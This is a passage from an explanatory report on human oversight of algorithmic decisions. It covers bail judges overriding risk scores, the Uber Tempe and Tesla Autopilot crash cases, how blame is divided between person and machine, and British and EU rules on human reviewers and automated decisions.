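The law was also about 150 pages long. It told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, and Albright removed those offences from her data. Another provision could still have affected lower-risk defendants differently from high-risk ones.

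A harder objection is that the recommendation may have contained information after all. The labels only rank people, and a judge who hears "moderate" doesn't know whether that means a 10% or a 40% chance of misconduct. When the legislature recommends releasing everyone at moderate risk, she might infer that the chance is fairly low. That inference, rather than a change in blame, could explain part of the effect near the upper cut-off. The objection is less convincing for people with no risk factors, because judges already knew they were safe.

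Albright also did not measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respect the legislature, or because giving a reason for departing from it is a small nuisance. Either would make some decisions easier or harder for judges without changing who gets blamed for them. Albright refers to "reputational cover" in her March 2024 draft, but in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website she says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", a broader claim that has better support.

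Two other studies fit this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges had not learned more about defendants, so public scrutiny is the more likely cause. However, a judge who became stricter with everyone before an election would also follow more recommendations to detain. Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

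Albright found a large effect on bail, and Stevenson and Doleac found a small effect on incarceration, but both findings could be right. Some people who went home without paying under the new law would have paid bail and gone home under the old one. Albright also counts only the first bail decision, which Kentucky judges can revise if the defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours.

### Judges who override the score

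The evidence so far shows whether judges follow a risk score, but not whether they should. To test the second question, Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a risk score. Judges there often overrode its recommendations, both to detain defendants recommended for release and to release defendants recommended for detention.

On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with releasing the same number of people by score alone. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score. Nearly 70% would have seen less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

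This is consistent with the suggestion from Dane County that recommendations may be too severe. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does even if someone has set a cut-off that leads to too many being detained. A court could then keep the ranking and move the cut-off.

Defendants released by the remaining 10% of judges had less misconduct than the score alone would have produced at the same release rate. Beating the score alone is the harder half of the test for synergy, but the study couldn't check whether these judges did better with a score than without one. A court would struggle to identify them from its usual records, because they overrode the score about as often as their colleagues, at similar points on the scale and for defendants with similar observable characteristics. They were also much like their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although a far smaller share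 had worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues trace the difference to information that the score leaves out. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The earlier case was almost irrelevant to the new defendant's risk, but it reminded judges that a bad release can have consequences for them. Albright notes that this behaviour also fits her account of blame.

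### The case for leaving the judge in charge

If a tenth of judges can improve on the score, a rule requiring every judge to follow it would make that tenth's decisions worse. A court could instead measure each judge's record by the same method and restrict overrides only for those who do badly. Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching the other judges what the best ones consider, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. They have not tested whether such training works, and they describe their evidence on why some judges do better as only suggestive.

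A judge also has more options than release or detention. In Dane County, she can order drug testing, monitoring or a ban on contacting someone. In the mid-Atlantic city, the more accurate judges were much more likely to order drug treatment or counselling, while the less accurate ones relied more on money. A score that predicts what a person will do if released does not show which condition would make him less likely to do it.

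Some overrides may also look like errors because the judge is pursuing another aim. She might accept a slightly higher risk for a parent whose children would otherwise go into care, or worry far more about one violent offence than about several missed court dates. Kentucky's score counted a new arrest and a missed court date as the same outcome. Angelova and colleagues checked part of this by repeating their analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar, so judges' views about which misconduct matters most don't explain why most of them did worse than the score.

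That leaves aims unrelated to misconduct, such as keeping a family together. In the city studied, the law lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only where these bear on the risk of misconduct. A judge there who releases a parent for the children's sake may be acting humanely, but she has no legal authority to do so. Where the law does allow such aims, a misconduct rate can't show whether a judge's overrides were right. A court would first have to decide how much extra risk those aims justify.

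## Driver assistance: the person at the wheel as the safeguard

A judge has a few minutes to decide what to do with a risk score, but a driver supervising a car's software may have only two or three seconds to notice and correct a mistake, perhaps after weeks without one.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when something goes wrong. From Level 3 upwards, the software watches the road while it is switched on. American courts have dealt with two deaths involving cars that relied on a person to watch the road. Prosecutors in Arizona charged only that person, while a jury in Florida ordered the manufacturer to pay damages.

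### What the software detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the software to drive a mapped route by itself, but during tests an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, as a Level 2 driver must. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

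| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car drove on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | Car drove on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | Car drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Car drove on |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Car drove on |
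| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | Operator took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

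Uber had deliberately built in the one-second delay, and told investigators that it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator got no alert during that second. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9 on that road, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Reaching the 7-metre limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. By rough arithmetic, braking at that limit at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to about 18.

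The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, the British test centre Thatcham Research repeated the crash on a track with a dummy and also found that the car stopped in time or slowed greatly. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the braking conflict, so Volvo's systems could stay on while Uber's software was driving.

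### What the operator did and what Uber could have known

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account with a streaming service was playing a television show throughout. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded problems, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, according to Newsday (2023).

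The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez therefore had more control over the outcome than the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone, though Uber had designed the conditions she worked in.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that operators grow less watchful when automation rarely fails. Uber had recently removed a safeguard against this risk. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. This allowed it to run more cars with the same staff. But the driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice a hazard or object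 if the driver used a phone.

Each car also had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings, and Uber said it usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber knew that some operators used phones at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its phone ban, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

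Relying on reports became less effective once operators worked alone, because no colleague was in the car to make one. Random checks would have taken little effort because Uber, unlike a hospital checking its overrides, only had to watch the video. Checking ten random moments from the drive on the night of the crash would have had a 98% chance of showing Vasquez looking down at the console at least once. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

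### Who faced charges

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings do not determine legal liability, and federal law keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages.

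The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see, because the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately. NTSB investigators also found that the road was much better lit than it appeared in the video.

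Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as the journalist David Shepardson reports. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charges. Vasquez's lawyer argued that the company should share the blame because it had left her without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", according to Newsday. That describes her duty fairly, but it leaves out how hard the job is to do for hours at a time.

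### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that he was bending down to pick up his phone, and that the car ran a stop sign and a red light before hitting a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

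Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. In a statement to Fortune (2025) at the start of the trial, Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" and said the crash had nothing to do with its technology. It also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that the car had defects and that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe "Autopilot" was, as *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports. They did not have to show that McGee was blameless. A driver can be careless with his phone partly because a manufacturer has led him to believe that the car will drive safely without his full attention.

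Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury cleared the company in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the victims were bystanders, and the judge ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

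In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reports that the jury faulted Tesla for letting drivers turn the system on when they weren't on highways. The jury set compensation for the death and injuries at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, meant as punishment, against Tesla alone.

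| | Share of fault | Share of the $129 million | Punitive damages | Owed under the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86.4 million | None | Nothing |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |

McGee owed nothing under the verdict because he was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). The plaintiffs could count only on whatever he had paid in the settlement towards his $86.4 million share. The punitive damages more than covered the shortfall, but they depended on a separate finding. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, quotes the judge's instruction defining gross negligence as "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. The jurors also had to consider Tesla's financial resources. The percentages of fault are therefore a poor guide to how much each party had to pay.

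The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the car's data. According to the Lincoln Daily News article *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, they hired a forensic expert who recovered evidence that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. A family without the money for an expert might have had to rely on the accounts of the driver and the manufacturer.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, Electrek (2026) reports. After the trial, it asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, partly because the jury had heard statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk. The judge refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

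Business groups told the court in July that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that such verdicts give companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation. If it were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the punitive damages would already be within it. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash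 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### How people divide blame between driver and car

The 67% that the jury assigned to the driver fits a pattern in experiments. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second wrongly intervened, so only the second made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second didn't intervene, so both made mistakes.

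When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person. Both fatal crashes resemble the second case, because the software failed to stop the car and the person failed to step in. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty software in cars with shared control, and that national regulation might be needed instead.

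In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take account of how difficult it is to take over from automation at short notice. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, yet still blamed the driver most. So explaining the problem of attention to a jury may not be enough to shift the blame.

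In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver when each made a mistake alone. This was true whether or not the situation was hard, although participants blamed both less when it was. A person at the wheel may therefore protect a manufacturer from blame it would receive if the car were driving alone.

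These participants read short stories, while the Benavides jurors heard weeks of evidence about one manufacturer's choices. The jurors' division of fault matches what Awad and colleagues found, but their punitive award does not look lenient toward the manufacturer. One verdict can't show how juries typically respond, especially since many such suits are settled or dismissed before reaching a jury.

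### Calculating responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to calculate blame rather than rely on intuition. One uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each party the average difference it makes when added. Suppose a death requires both a software failure and an inattentive operator. The death occurs only when the second of these is added, and each is second in half of the orders, so each gets half the responsibility.

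Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that such methods tend to blame whoever contributes more to the task. They start by comparing a choice with an alternative:

blameworthiness = max{0, P(harm given the choice) − P(harm given the alternative)}

Suppose that software makes 95 of 100 decisions and gets two wrong, while a person makes the other five and gets one wrong. The software caused two of the three errors because it made most of the decisions. But if the person would have got four of those 95 wrong, giving them to the software prevented two errors. The difference, two minus four, is negative, so the formula sets the blameworthiness of choosing the software to zero.

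The same formula can assess Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a serious crash in a year was 4% with one operator and 1% with two. The blameworthiness of the decision is the difference, 0.03, even though the software did the driving in both cases. Qi and colleagues multiply this result by a factor of up to 1 to allow for cost savings. A factor of 0.8 would lower it to 0.024. The formula does not determine how much cost savings should reduce blame, so the company and the victim's family could disagree about the factor and both do the arithmetic correctly.

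Applying the method to a particular accident means determining whether a person working without the software would have made the same mistake, and whether the software had signaled for help.

| Would a person alone have made the same mistake? | Did the software ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The software and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
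| Yes | No | The software and whoever designed the rule for asking |

In the last row, the software and its designer are responsible even though asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues judge them by what a responsible system should have done with the information it was expected to have, and such a system would have asked. Under this standard, unlike one that blames the largest cause, a party can deserve blame for an omission that made no difference.

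The table would put all the responsibility for the Tempe crash on the software and its designers, because an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg and the car sounded no alert until a fifth of a second before impact. The criminal case did the reverse and held Vasquez, the driver, responsible. But the method assumes that the person joins in only when the software asks, as a doctor might when a model refers a difficult scan, whereas Vasquez had to watch the road all the time.

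To include that duty, one can apply the first formula to her choice too, comparing the risk when she looked at the console with the risk if she had watched the road. Her blameworthiness is then high, but Uber's does not fall. Both can score close to 1 if either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would almost certainly have prevented the death. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, unlike a jury's percentages, which must total 100, so that each point of blame for the driver reduces the manufacturer's share. The formula is therefore better suited to deciding whether each party acted badly than to dividing damages between them.

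### The British alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle responsibility for a crash before it happens. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers.

In some authorised cars, a person has to be in a position to take control if asked. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, including for speeding or a fatal failure to brake. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and for being fit to drive, since they may have to take over.

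The company that holds the authorisation, called the authorised self-driving entity, must make sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If it does not, the government can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can also face charges. Under a 2018 law, an injured person can usually claim from the car's insurer without having to prove a defect, whereas the Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict. After paying a claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from the company.

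A car that needs the person to take over must issue a "transition demand" and give them a set period to respond. During that period, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and the person keeps their immunity unless they take control sooner. If they haven't responded by the end of it, they lose the immunity and can face prosecution as a driver. The company must still make sure that the car handles this situation safely, for example by stopping. Too short a period would recreate the problem in Tempe, where the alert came too late for anyone to act on it.

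The Act would not have protected McGee or Vasquez. Both had to watch the road, so neither car could have counted as self-driving, and a British driver in the same position keeps a driver's ordinary duties. The Act's main change for driver assistance is to make it an offence to market a car not authorised as self-driving in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. This addresses the plaintiffs' complaint about the name "Autopilot" but not the difficulty of staying alert.

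The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions depend on regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would bring forward pilots of passenger services without a safety driver to spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists in Britain still have no immunity in late 2026, whatever their car can do.

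## European law: the duty to appoint a human overseer

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act frees some people at the wheel from having to watch the road, but the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to appoint someone to watch many other systems. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as much medical software, and AI used for certain listed sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and parts of education and public administration.

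The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore start using a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep it for years without appointing an overseer under the Act.

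Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk group. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, quotes the Commission's draft view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox, in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, explains that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, and that oversight is one of the conditions a high-risk system has to meet anyway.

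The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that some automated decision-making therefore falls outside it. A program that only matches insurance claims against a list might be one example. California's insurance law, by contrast, covers any algorithm.

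### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended in July 2026, is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, for instance, might show the CV before the score and instruct employers to allow time for reading it.

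The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column below gives measurements that would show whether she can do it, though the article doesn't require any of them.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions | How many overseers notice when the system gets worse |
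| Stay aware of automation bias | How often she accepts wrong outputs |
| Interpret the output correctly | How often she misreads a score |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Correction and retention rates on seeded cases |
| Stop the system safely | Time from the first sign of trouble to a safe stop |

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person rejected 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, together they would stop 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to find the same faces hard to tell apart. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where national or EU law may treat a second check as disproportionate.

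The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at work.

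A deployer also acquires the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV sorter would have to design the oversight as well as staff it.

The 2026 amendments weakened a broader duty on training. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

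### No required correction rate

Neither article sets a minimum correction rate, a minimum time per case or a limit on how many cases one person may oversee. The deployer also remains free to organise its own staff. Article 15 of the Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy. A buyer will therefore know *p* in the formula for joint accuracy, but not the two rates that describe the reviewer.

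A regulator could still argue that "effectively" implies a test, since nobody can know whether oversight is effective without measuring its effect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers catch problems. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff took a course, but only an experiment with known errors would show whether they press the button in time.

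The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the instructions warn about the bias, but can't see whether an overseer still has the warning in mind after two hundred cases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, raise this problem and find that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. They argue that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. A provider's warning doesn't change how many cases an overseer gets or whether she loses a bonus for working slowly, because the deployer decides both. Awareness of the bias may also not be enough, as participants in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct first answers when the tool contradicted them.

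Later guidance could fill some of these gaps. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles, but it had not issued them when it published its draft on classification in May 2026. If the guidelines recommended seeded cases and a sampling plan, many deployers would probably follow them, although only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

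### When a score counts as the decision

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to many of these systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent are exempt, but they still require safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

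The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an incentive to add a reviewer who only approves the software's output. If a bank clerk formally refuses each loan that the software rejects, the bank can claim that a person decided and that the article does not apply. The applicant would then lose her right to human intervention.

The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for details of how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA refused, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain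 it because it did not know the calculation.

The test is therefore how much the score influences the outcome, not who signs the decision. Chiodo and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that the lender's staff considered nothing else relevant to creditworthiness, so software could easily have done their part. The Court's phrase is broader, since a lender can draw strongly on a score and still look briefly at an applicant's salary. The Court set no percentage, but the referring court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. It is less clear what would follow if a lender departed from the score in one case out of ten, since that rate alone would not show whether anyone had assessed the cases.

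### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

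The British Act also allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances, but keeps the tightest limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people when it makes a significant decision this way, and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Whether a reviewer's work was meaningful therefore has less effect on the decision's lawfulness and more on the person's right to these safeguards.

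The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addressed the same question in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. It expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it alongside other factors. It also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. This test concerns how reviewers work, so an organisation could pass it with careful reviewers who miss most of the system's errors.

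### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may use their discretion, and some demand meaningful human input. He argues that all three approaches depend on people judging the quality of an algorithm's output and correcting its errors, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

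His second argument is that if overseers can't catch the errors, requiring human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law helps put the person in that position.

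Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would place the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, rather than on a front-line worker afterwards.

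*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) supports much of Green's diagnosis. This TechDispatch paper comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, for example that a system will hand over to a person in unusual cases. Seven concern how people and systems interact, for example that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, or that explanations always improve oversight. The other three are that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

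Several of its examples involve staff who had formal authority but could not easily use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients based on mismatched income data, many employees processed the notices without proper review. Their managers set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

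Fairness may suffer for similar reasons. TechDispatch describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Those who received advice were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests openly. An overseer with the competence and authority that Article 26 requires could still behave this way.

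Most of these examples are known failures, so they show that each assumption can be wrong, but they don't show how often. They also differ in what went wrong. Better training might have helped the Polish advisers, but Robodebt's staff needed different targets.

TechDispatch recommends improving oversight rather than replacing it. Its suggestions include showing trainees examples of the system's errors, giving reviewers enough time and having outsiders audit how far they rely on the system. One such audit found that police followed the risk assessments of Viogén, a Spanish domestic violence tool, in 95% of cases. The paper notes that this agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers exercise independent judgement.

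It also defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard is demanding because an organisation can show that it complies only by measuring both the errors its reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. But the paper does not interpret the law, so nobody has to apply this definition to Article 14.

### What a duty to oversee can still achieve

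A defender of the AI Act could accept all of Green's claims about people's ability to catch errors and still support the duty to appoint an overseer. Once the law requires one, a person affected by a decision can ask who the overseer was, what training she had and whether she could have decided otherwise. The deployer must tell people that it used the system, so they know to ask. In many cases, the Act also gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An investigator can begin with the system's logs.

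A duty to appoint a human overseer can matter even if the oversight is poor. The contract claim against UnitedHealth rests on the insurer's own promise about who would decide. If a company has made no such promise, a regulator can still test whether it met its statutory duty.

This defence has limits. Article 26 covers only the logs that the system generates, which need not show what the overseer read or thought. Deployers also have to keep those logs for only six months. One of Cigna's patients waited seven months for an outside reviewer to overturn his denial, and a deployer that kept logs for the minimum period might have deleted the evidence by then. Finally, contesting decisions helps only the people who do it, and as with insurance appeals, the wrong decisions that people accept remain uncounted.

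Green's alternative has drawbacks too. An agency's evidence would become outdated when the provider changed the model. A long approval process could also keep out a tool that outperforms the officials it would assist. In one American city, for example, a risk score outperformed most of the bail judges. A fair review would have to compare the algorithm with current practice, not with perfect decisions.

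A government could, however, combine the two approaches by demanding evidence before adoption and requiring an overseer, records and a right of appeal afterwards. The AI Act takes the second approach. It also requires providers to assess their systems before selling them, but it does not require any public body to prove that the planned human oversight will catch errors.

### How much a person can change

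A designer can't tell from the words "meaningful" and "effective" what the person should be able to do. Chiodo and colleagues try to make this precise with an idea from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In their account, the human is the outside source. A question counts as "real" only if the human's answer can change the output in some way other than stopping the machine.

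Counting the real questions separates the three set-ups they distinguish. Each tends to fail in its own way.

| Set-up | Real questions | What the person can change | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Only whether the process stops | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage to intervene |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The final answer | Unclear output, poor interface, too little time, a single biased judgement |
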